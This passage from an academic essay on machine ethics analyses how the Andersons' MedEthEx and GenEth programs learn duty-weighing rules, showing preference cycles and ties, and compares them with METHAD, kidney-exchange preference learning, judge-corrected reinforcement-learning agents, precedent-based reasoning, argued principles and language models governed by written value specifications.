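These comparisons involved two actions at a time, but robots often have more options. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) describe programming a humanoid robot, Nao, with a learned principle for dealing with patients who do not take their medicine. The robot can wait, remind the patient, or notify an overseer. Under the principle, it should challenge the patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This is close to MedEthEx's rule, but the wording omits the condition that the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous.

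In their paper on GenEth, Anderson and Anderson claim more generally that a principle can define a transitive relation, which a machine can use to sort any list of actions into ranked groups, with equally good actions in the same group.

MedEthEx's four clauses do not guarantee such a ranking. Suppose a missed dose could do severe harm, and someone gives the robot's three actions the following levels.

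| Action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Remind the patient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notify the overseer | +2 | 0 | −2 |

Waiting is preferable to notifying, because it leads by 4 on autonomy and clause 1 requires only 3. Notifying is preferable to reminding, because it leads by 2 on non-maleficence and trails by 2 on autonomy, which clause 3 allows. Reminding is preferable to waiting by the same margins. None of these preferences holds in reverse, so they form a cycle and no action is best.

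The circle comes from the thresholds in the clauses. Under clause 3, preventing harm can justify losing 2 levels of autonomy, and the robot can take two such steps, from waiting to reminding and from reminding to notifying. Together, the steps lose 4 levels, and under clause 1 no amount of harm prevention can justify that loss.

As an adviser, MedEthEx would handle this fairly well. Anderson and colleagues designed it to recommend an action only if that action beats all the others, so here it would recommend nothing and leave the decision to the doctor. A robot that did nothing would in effect be waiting, which is one of the three actions being compared. If the robot instead compared two actions and then compared the winner with the third, whichever action it considered last would always win.

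The Andersons have a partial defence, because autonomy levels of 0 and −2 lie outside the dilemma they trained MedEthEx on, and the levels in the table are illustrative, not Nao's actual settings. But the circle does not depend on those two levels. The same three preferences would follow if waiting scored +2 on autonomy, reminding +1 and notifying −1, with the other levels unchanged. The original definitions rule out this combination too, since +1 and +2 describe different kinds of refusal, and one patient's refusal cannot be both.

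A better explanation is that the program learned to compare two actions and is now ranking three. The learning procedure checks the rule against each judged pair separately, but never checks whether its rankings of different pairs are consistent with one another. Anderson and Anderson say that a full eldercare robot would need a more complicated principle. Their imagined robot chooses throughout the day among charging its battery, visiting residents, fetching a nurse and delivering medicine, so its principle would have to compare many more pairs.

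W.D. could not have this problem, because its weighted totals always rank the actions. When the Andersons replaced weights with clauses, they got a rule that fits MedEthEx's four verdicts on their scale but does not guarantee a ranking.

GenEth's driving rule does not produce such circles, but it does not sort actions into ranked groups either. We can give the car in the pedestrian case a third option, braking hard in its lane, which prevents some of the harm.

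| Action | Staying in lane | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +1 | −2 |
| Swerve | −1 | +2 |
| Brake hard | +1 | +1 |

The rule ranks carrying on equal to swerving, and swerving equal to braking. But braking is clearly preferable to carrying on, so the three cannot all be equal. Treating all actions linked by ties or cycles of preference as equal would make the ranking consistent, but braking would then rank no higher than carrying on and running the pedestrian over.

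### What a new case can correct

These faults are unusually easy to repair. Anderson and colleagues designed MedEthEx's training program to modify a clause if a counterexample turns up. GenEth's help system also suggests what type of case might refine the rule.

Suppose an ethicist enters the case of the pedestrian and the clear lane, and marks swerving as preferable. Carrying on becomes a negative example that clause 1 wrongly covers. The simplest way to exclude it while still covering case 2 is to add a condition that an action may score at most 1 lower than the alternative on preventing harm. The car should then swerve, and the number of ties falls from 2,575 to 2,035. The ethicist would need another case for clause 2, because it would still allow a car to swerve at a pedestrian to avoid damaging itself on a bale of hay. If that case led to the same condition, 955 ties would remain, or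 26%.

So two well-chosen cases could remove more than half of the ties. The ethicist has to think of them, but a program could help by listing the combinations in which the rule holds in both directions and prompting the ethicist to judge the ones that look realistic.

However, new verdicts are not always enough. Many people would say that the eldercare robot should preferably remind the patient, otherwise wait, and notify the overseer only as a last resort. No rule of the Andersons' kind can produce this ranking from the levels in the table. Going from waiting to reminding gains 2 levels on non-maleficence and loses 2 on autonomy, and so does going from reminding to notifying. The program learns only from differentials, so its rule cannot favor one step and reject the other.

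The ethicist would have to change a level instead. If reminding scores +1 on autonomy and the other levels stay the same, a reminder lowers the patient's autonomy by 1 level and notification lowers it by a further 3. MedEthEx's existing clauses then rank reminding first, waiting second and notifying last. The circle disappears without new training because the ethicist has decided that a reminder is only a small intrusion.

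### Reading a rule and trusting it

We could find all these faults because the Andersons' programs write their rules down. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* argues that a machine's good behaviour does not justify trusting it unless it can also explain its decisions, and that people can easily understand logical rules. Anderson and Anderson chose their method partly for this reason. They contrast it with support vector machines, another learning technique, whose models they say have almost no explanatory power.

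GenEth also displays a graph that links each case to its duties and to the clause it satisfies. This makes errors easier to find, including one in the article itself. According to the article's text, case 1 satisfies the fourth clause and case 5 the fifth, but in the printed rule case 1 satisfies the fifth and case 5 the fourth. A reader can find this error by checking the cases against the rule by hand. A similar error in a description of the 24 hidden units in Guarini's neural network would be much harder to find.

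The objection that learned systems are opaque therefore has little force against the rule itself, though it may still apply to the ethicist's reasons for choosing particular levels.

Anderson and Anderson want to use the links between clauses and training cases to justify actions as well as to find mistakes. A machine could cite the clause that favoured its action, then the training case behind that clause, as a justification by analogy. A car that stayed in its lane and hit the pedestrian would cite clause 1 and case 2, the driver weaving along an empty road. This explanation is accurate but doesn't justify the action, because lane-keeping could settle case 2 only while nobody was in danger. It would show an engineer where the fault lay and tell the pedestrian's family that no one had considered this situation.

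Another objection to learned behaviour is that it is unprincipled, since the learner may have picked up a pattern that merely happens to fit its examples. Writing the pattern down does not answer this objection, because a clause with no condition about some duty has two possible explanations, and the printed rule looks the same under both.

- MedEthEx's clause 1 has no condition about harm because of the patient who refused the antibiotic. Severe harm was at stake, and the ethicist still judged that the doctor should accept the refusal. Whether or not that verdict is correct, somebody considered the matter.
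- GenEth's clause 1 has no condition about harm because no training case set better lane-keeping against more harm. Nobody had judged that harm was irrelevant, and the program treated the lack of a counterexample as permission.

By contrast, GenEth's clause 4 does have a condition about harm, which we can trace to the verdict on the driver who was speeding to hospital. Without that condition, the clause would have had the car take control from the driver. GenEth could make its rules more trustworthy by marking which conditions and omissions a training case had tested.

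Anderson and Anderson also think it essential to demonstrate that autonomous systems will not violate people's rights. A readable rule makes this possible, since a computer could check all 3,645 combinations in well under a second. Here, however, the check shows that the rule lacks this guarantee. A designer could provide it by adding a condition to every clause that no action counts as preferable if it trails by 2 or more on preventing harm. The car would then have to swerve to avoid the pedestrian. All six verdicts are compatible with this condition but do not require it in every clause, so the guarantee would come from the designer rather than the cases.

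## Other ways of dividing moral content between designers and data

Researchers outside the Andersons' group have divided the work between designers and data in other ways, and their systems avoid some of the problems with the Andersons' programs. We can compare the systems by who supplies the moral considerations, who decides whether each one counts for or against an action, how the considerations are weighed, and whether a case can add a new one. In MedEthEx, the duties came from a textbook, the designers fixed whether each one counts for or against an action, the program weighs them using learned clauses, and no case can add a duty. GenEth differs mainly in letting an ethicist add duties while entering cases.

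### A clinical adviser with learned connections

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program that advises on whether to go ahead with a medical treatment. It uses the same principles as MedEthEx but covers many more dilemmas, including abortion, consent in minors and futile treatment. Meier and colleagues decided against logical rules because these allow only true and false, and because a rule covering so many interacting factors would be long and convoluted.

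METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network whose nodes have readable labels. The user answers 20 questions, such as how likely the treatment is to prolong the patient's life and how capable the patient is of making the decision. The answers feed into nodes for beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy, which influence the recommendation. Each node adds up the values it receives, multiplied by the strengths of the connections, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle. A final value near 1 strongly favours treatment, and a value near 0 strongly opposes it.

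Medical ethicists advised on which nodes to include and which to connect. The program then learned the strength and sign of each connection with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random guesses, combines the best-performing ones and adds occasional random changes. Unlike MedEthEx, it could in principle have discovered that a factor counts against treatment when the ethicists expected it to count in favour.

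The training data came from 69 casebook cases. If a casebook gave no solution, the team's ethicists entered the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. METHAD therefore learns to predict committees' decisions, which Meier and colleagues say are not objectively right. The team preferred committees to courts, because what is legal is not always ethical, and to opinion surveys, because they cannot include enough clinical detail.

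METHAD's answers matched the expected ones in 92% of training cases and 75% of new cases. Agreement on new cases ranged from 92% for refusals of treatment to 60% for futile treatment and 27% for mental health, a category with only three cases. These figures are hard to interpret. Meier and colleagues do not report how often the expected answer was to treat, so we don't know how well a program would do by always giving the more common answer. They also added slightly altered copies of some cases without saying whether a case could be used for training and its copy for testing. If so, some of the new cases closely resembled training cases. Each training run used about 46 cases to set 54 connections, so quite different settings probably fit the training cases about equally well.

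METHAD's most interesting failure concerned competent patients who refuse a very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion. Its output was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 too high, which made it too favourable to treating these patients against their will. This resembles the difficulty with fixed weights in MedEthEx's four cases, because METHAD also adds up considerations and so can let a large benefit outweigh autonomy.

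The team reduced the error by adding variants in which autonomy decides the case. METHAD learned the corrected behaviour from cases, but the designers chose those cases to teach behaviour they already wanted. There is nothing wrong with this, though it means that METHAD's respect for competent refusals is not independent evidence that such respect is right.

METHAD cannot add a question to its questionnaire by itself. Meier and colleagues explain that if the questionnaire left out loss of quality of life, the program might learn to recommend any treatment that prolonged life enough, even if the extra time would be excruciating. People can add nodes by hand, but the program would not detect that one was missing.

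Like MedEthEx, METHAD omits justice, but for a more principled reason. Countries disagree about how to distribute medical care fairly, so including justice would have required the team to take a side. Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are supposed to let doctors avoid choosing between moral theories, but Meier and colleagues observe that the principle of justice requires a similar choice.

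Patients, rather than designers or training cases, supply one part of the weighing. They use a slider to indicate how much they value a longer life compared with a better one, so two patients with the same prognosis can receive different advice. MedEthEx has no equivalent, since the levels the ethicist assigns determine how much a few more months are worth.

Meier and colleagues acknowledge that some critics reject the whole approach. They quote the philosopher Rosemarie Tong, who thinks morality is more than following rules or applying principles appropriately, and ask whether empathy should guide such decisions instead of calculation. For now, they suggest using METHAD to train students or give informal guidance, and do not intend it to run unsupervised.

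### Asking the public what should count

A designer who doubts that experts should choose the considerations can ask other people. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) did this for kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors who are willing but incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Several sets often tie, and the learned weights break the ties.

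Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that a policy for allocating kidneys should take into account, and four that it should not. Respondents named age 80 times as something that should count, health-related behaviour 53 times, other aspects of health 44 times and having dependents 18 times. The researchers kept the top three. They admit that age had an advantage because the instructions mentioned it as an example.

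They then gave each feature two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These make eight types of patient. Another 289 people chose between the members of all 28 possible pairs. From these choices, the researchers estimated a score *p* for each type with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

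*pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*).

| Patient | Aged 30 | Aged 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely drinks, no cancer | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 | 0.024 |
| Drinks heavily, no cancer | 0.103 | 0.011 |
| Drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that about 70% of people (0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103)) would choose a 30-year-old who has had cancer over a 30-year-old who drinks heavily.

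These scores test MedEthEx's assumption of monotonicity. Each type of patient has its own score, so the scores could have shown that people prefer younger patients in general but older ones among heavy drinkers. Instead, in all 12 pairs that differ in only one feature, the younger patient, the lighter drinker or the one without cancer scores higher, so monotonicity holds here, at least for three features with two values each.

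The features are also not quite independent. If heavy drinking and past cancer each reduced a 30-year-old's score by a fixed proportion, a patient with both would score 0.236 × 0.103, or 0.024. The actual score is 0.036, so each disadvantage counts for somewhat less when the patient also has the other.

The researchers still made several decisions that affected the result. Dependents might have mattered a good deal, but participants in the second survey could not show this, because the cut-off had removed dependents from the list. Age would probably have mattered less if the patients had been 50 and 55. Freedman and colleagues also decided that the number of transplants always comes first, so two patients with the lowest score take priority over one with the highest. They had good reason to, since nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients. But this is a larger moral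 decision than any that the weights settle.

The sizes of the weights mattered very little, but using weights at all did make a difference. In a simulation, replacing the weights with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, produced almost the same matches. With weights, the favoured 30-year-olds received a match nearly twice as often as the patients with the lowest score, whereas an algorithm without weights matched about 62% of every type. Nearly all of this difference was among patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types.

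A single set of weights also hides disagreement between people. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, therefore learned a distribution over people's preferences and drew weights from it during matching. This gives minority views some influence, but the random draw can determine which patient wins a tie.

### Learning the scale as well as the weights

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, model each person separately, using the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected to study whether people's answers are stable. Their program first learns how a person converts each feature into a score, and then adds up the scores. For instance, someone may care whether a patient has dependents but not how many. The program thus learns the spacing between a feature's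 levels, which MedEthEx's designers fixed when they chose the numbers for each level.

One participant cared mostly about dependents and drinking, and considered years of life gained only for patients with no dependents. This feature therefore stops mattering in some contexts, which the Andersons' programs could not learn because they store only differentials. Two patients who each have one child have a differential of 0 for dependents, and so do two patients who have none. The years of life gained should settle the choice only between the childless pair, but a rule based on differentials has to treat both pairs alike.

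Cousins and colleagues assume monotonicity. They say it suits these kidney features but researchers have to justify it for each new subject. This approach is more cautious than building monotonicity into the definition of a duty.

Their results also show that a program's accuracy tells us little about how someone reasons. On average, their model correctly predicted 90% of choices in each of the two studies they used. Ordinary logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, averaged 90% in one and 89% in the other. For the participant who cared about dependents, their model was right 78% of the time and logistic regression 76%. Despite this similar accuracy, the two methods describe that person's rule quite differently, and the difference could matter a great deal to a patient.

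### Learning priorities from a judge's corrections

All these programs learn from a choice between options. A program can learn more from a correction that includes a reason. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes such corrections for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which normally learn whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Baum and colleagues add a module that blocks actions that conflict with the agent's moral reasons, and a judge who tells the agent what it should have done and why.

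In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it steps onto a square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the water. People also fall in by themselves and drown unless the agent pulls them out. The agent starts with no moral reasons and might learn them as follows.

1. The agent ignores a drowning person. The judge says that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning, and the agent adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them".
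2. The agent pushes someone off the bridge. After another correction, it adds the rule "if someone is on the bridge, wait".
3. Someone is drowning, and someone else is standing on the bridge between the agent and the water. The agent cannot follow both rules and has not ranked them, so it picks one at random and waits. The judge says that it should have rescued the drowning person, and the agent ranks rescuing above waiting.
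4. When the two rules next conflict, the agent goes to the rescue, even if that means pushing someone off the bridge.

Here a case can add a reason, and the judge's correction also determines which action the reason favours. But the agent can use only facts that its designers have labelled, such as "someone is drowning". The designers also specify in advance which moves count as waiting or rescuing. If the judge said the agent should have waited because the person on the bridge could not swim, the agent could not represent that reason.

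The agent weighs duties only by ranking them, with no levels or amounts. After step 3, it rescues one drowning person whether there is one person in the way or five. The ranking also contradicts Ross, who held that the duty not to harm is more stringent than the duty to help. The learning method favours neither view, since a judge who agreed with Ross would have said nothing when the agent waited.

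A single correction can also set more rankings than the judge intended. The agent ranks the new reason above every reason it was acting on, including any that did not conflict with it. Suppose it was waiting at the bridge and also reporting a fire by radio, which it could have done during a rescue. After the correction, the agent would rank rescuing above reporting fires, although nobody had compared the two.

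If the judge wants the agent to wait only when the person on the bridge cannot swim, a fixed ranking cannot capture that rule, and the judge's corrections will contradict one another. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent corrections to future research. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a more flexible kind of theory, developed by the philosopher John Horty, in which reasons can change the ranking. The fact that someone cannot swim could then be a reason to rank waiting above rescuing.

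Baum and colleagues describe a design and report no experiments. For a first version, they plan to replace the human judge with a program that applies a theory written by hand. The agent would then learn, one correction at a time, a ranking that its designers could have given it directly. This is a sensible way to test the learning mechanism, but the moral content would still be top-down, even though the agent acquired it gradually.

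### How a precedent constrains the next decision

Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty's *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (2022) inspired the procedure for learning from corrections. Law is also an obvious model for building up norms one decision at a time, since courts decide new cases partly by looking at precedents. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes a project by Horty, the logician Agata Ciabattoni and the computer scientist Cristinel Mateis that aims to derive complex norms from simple decisions in a similar way.

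Consider how precedents might guide an eldercare robot that has to decide whether to report a missed dose.

| Case | Reasons to report | Reasons not to report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The missed dose could harm the patient | The patient has asked for privacy | A person decides that the robot should report, because of the harm |
| B | The same, and the patient seems confused | The same | Report, because of case A |
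| C | The same as in case A | The same, and the patient may stop accepting any help | Open |

Case A settles case B, which adds a reason to report and no reason not to, but it does not settle case C, which adds a reason against reporting. Somebody has to decide case C, and that decision then becomes a precedent too.

The step from case A to case B requires monotonicity, since it assumes that a patient's confusion never counts against reporting. A system that uses precedents therefore still relies on the main assumption in the Andersons' programs, but it can more easily leave a case undecided when the precedents don't settle it. If MedEthEx's training cases were treated as precedents, they would leave open the two doubtful refusals in which harm but no benefit is at stake.

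The reason behind a decision can settle more cases than the decision alone. Suppose the ethicist had said that the harm to the cancer patient was enough to justify the doctor trying again. The precedent would then cover patients who face harm without lost benefit, and both open cases would be settled. Anderson and colleagues cited harm and lost benefit together, so their reason does not settle those cases.

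### Principles from argument and facts from data

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, divide the work in the opposite way. They argue that a machine may learn facts from data but should not learn moral principles that way, because descriptions of what people do or believe cannot by themselves establish what people ought to do.

They give the example of a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded street in New York, it might have learned to jostle people and become a "demon wheelchair". The wheelchair learned good manners because its designers chose to train it among well-mannered pedestrians, so its behavior came partly from the designers' own moral standards. Those of METHAD's designers similarly shaped the extra cases that taught it to respect competent refusals.

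Kim and colleagues also discuss research that infers moral preferences from people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Leaving race out of the dilemmas prevents a program from learning racial bias, but they say this is itself an ethical choice, and that the result is neither an accurate record of a culture's values nor a justified set of principles. Freedman and colleagues similarly left some features out when allocating kidneys, but their choice was better justified because they first asked people which features ought to count.

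In place of learned principles, Kim and colleagues use three that they derive by argument: generalisation, maximising utility and respect for autonomy. Each principle implies conditions that an action must meet, and data can help to establish whether it meets them. The generalisation test is the clearest example. Hooker and Kim write it, for an agent *a* with reasons *C* and action *A*, as

◇P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*(*C*(*x*) → *A*(*x*))).

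The agent must be able to rationally believe that it is possible to have these reasons and act on them while everyone else with the same reasons acts on them too.

Their example is an ambulance driver who is late for a meeting and turns on the siren although there is no emergency. His reasons are that he has to be on time, that he will be late without the siren and that he can get away with it. If every ambulance driver did this, the city would start checking and he could no longer get away with it, so his plan fails the test. Whether the city would react this way is a factual question, and a machine could learn the answer from records of how cities have dealt with similar abuses.

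An ethicist's verdict on a case cannot change the principle. If an ethicist thought that the driver acted rightly, the system would not adjust anything, but evidence showing that no city ever checks might change the system's verdict. The Andersons' programs, by comparison, let ethicists' verdicts change the rule and have no separate way to learn facts.

This division avoids the need for trustworthy verdicts, but someone still has to describe the action. Suppose the driver said that he uses the siren only when he is late for an appointment with his boss. That happens so rarely that the city might never notice, so the plan would pass. Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring the most general description that is true of his reasoning. If he would also use the siren to collect his children on time, his boss is not part of the reason. But applying this requirement means knowing what he would do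 in other situations, which he may not know himself. The description can decide the verdict, much as the level the ethicist sets for autonomy does in MedEthEx.

Kim and colleagues argue that if we are going to judge a learned rule by independent principles, we may as well start with those principles. This is persuasive only if we have principles that we trust more than our verdicts about cases. Ross would deny that any such principle settles what to do when duties conflict, and a utilitarian would accept only one of their three principles. So we would still have to decide whose morality a machine should follow, because we would have to choose whose argument it should follow. Every available action might also fail one of these pass-or-fail tests, in which case the tests would give no answer but weighing would.

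### Language models with written values

Developers of language models also write down what they want their systems to value. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

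This looks a lot like a list of prima facie duties, since it is short, people wrote it in advance, and its items can conflict. If a patient asks a model to help him hide from his doctor that he has stopped taking his medicine, faithfulness to his intent and respect for his agency conflict with preventing harm and perhaps with honesty. As in a duty-weighting system, the list does not contain a formula for every such conflict, so the model has to learn much of the weighing in training.

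However, the five values do not have equal standing. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation and sets firm boundaries that a model must respect whatever else is at stake. As with the kidney exchange's rule that the number of transplants always comes first, the designers have settled some conflicts before any weighing begins. Within the boundaries, OpenAI relies on the model's judgement in cases its instructions don't cover. In that respect, its approach is closer to Ross's than the Andersons' is, because the Andersons wanted a learned rule to replace judgement.

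A language model also does much of what an ethicist does for MedEthEx. It reads a description of the patient in ordinary words, so nobody has to enter a −2 for harm. It may also consider something not on the list, such as the patient's promise to his daughter to complete the treatment, because it has learned about promises from a vast amount of text. A missing duty is therefore less of a problem than for MedEthEx, which gives identical advice about any two patients with the same levels. But the model can also learn considerations from that text that nobody approved, and the written list does not show which ones it has learned.

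MedEthEx and a language model also differ in how easily we can inspect what they have learned. MedEthEx's four clauses fit in a small table, and we could check them against all 18 cases. A language model has no comparable rule that we can print, and nothing guarantees that it will always count more serious harm more heavily against an action. Its training may make this likely, but we would have to test it.

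Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make the related complaint that developers who use reinforcement learning usually let people train an agent or give feedback on its behaviour without asking whether that feedback is suitable. The agent's only real justification for an action is then that it maximised the reward. A language model can write a much better justification about harm and honesty, but that justification may not describe what produced the answer. By contrast, a clause that GenEth cites did determine the result, even if the clause is a bad one.

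OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, much as the judge gives a reason with each correction. A reason can help a learner with cases the correction did not cover, and could have helped with MedEthEx's two open cases. But we cannot look up which reasons a language model has adopted, so we have to infer them from its behaviour.

Researchers can study how a model weighs considerations by giving it the same choices as people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) does this with kidney dilemmas from earlier research on human indecision. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) examines whether models hesitate and disagree over medical resources as people do, or converge on a different strategy. These dilemmas concern features of patients, such as age, rather than the values on OpenAI's list, but a researcher could also give models and people pairs of answers that set honesty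 against care.

A researcher could then calculate a score for each value, as Freedman and colleagues did for each type of patient. But the scores would summarise the model's choices without showing how it made them. Logistic regression did well on the kidney data, but fixed weights can predict nine choices out of ten and still miss that a person ignores one feature whenever another is present. Similarly, a model might rank honesty above care in most test questions but reverse the order for frightened patients, and an average score would hide this.

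### The systems compared

Apart from language models, none of these systems can take account of a consideration that no person has named, labelled or put into a question. In this comparison, that finding about the Andersons' programs holds more widely than the others. Whether a consideration counts for or against an option depends less on the designers, since it could be learned from data in both METHAD and the first kidney study.

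| System | Who supplies the considerations? | Who or what fixes their direction? | Form of the weighing | Can a case add a consideration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | A textbook | The designers | Learned clauses | No |
| GenEth | An ethicist | The ethicist, in practice | Learned clauses | Yes, if the ethicist names it |
| METHAD | A textbook and the designers' 20 questions | Training | Learned connections, plus the patient's own preferences | No, people have to change the map |
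| Kidney exchange (Freedman and colleagues) | The public, with a cut-off by the researchers | People's choices | A learned score for each type of patient, used only to break ties | No, it takes a new survey |
| Individual kidney choices (Cousins and colleagues) | Researchers | Learned effects that must each run one way | A learned scale for each feature, then a sum | No |
| Agent with a moral judge (Baum and colleagues) | The judge, from facts that designers have labelled | The judge | A learned ranking without amounts | Yes, if the fact has a label |
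| Argued principles (Kim and colleagues) | Philosophical argument | Philosophical argument | Tests that an action passes or fails | No, data can change only factual beliefs |
| Language model with written values | The developers, and whatever else the model learned from text | The written values, as far as training instils them | Learned, with no explicit rule | Not to the written list, but the model may respond to unlisted considerations |
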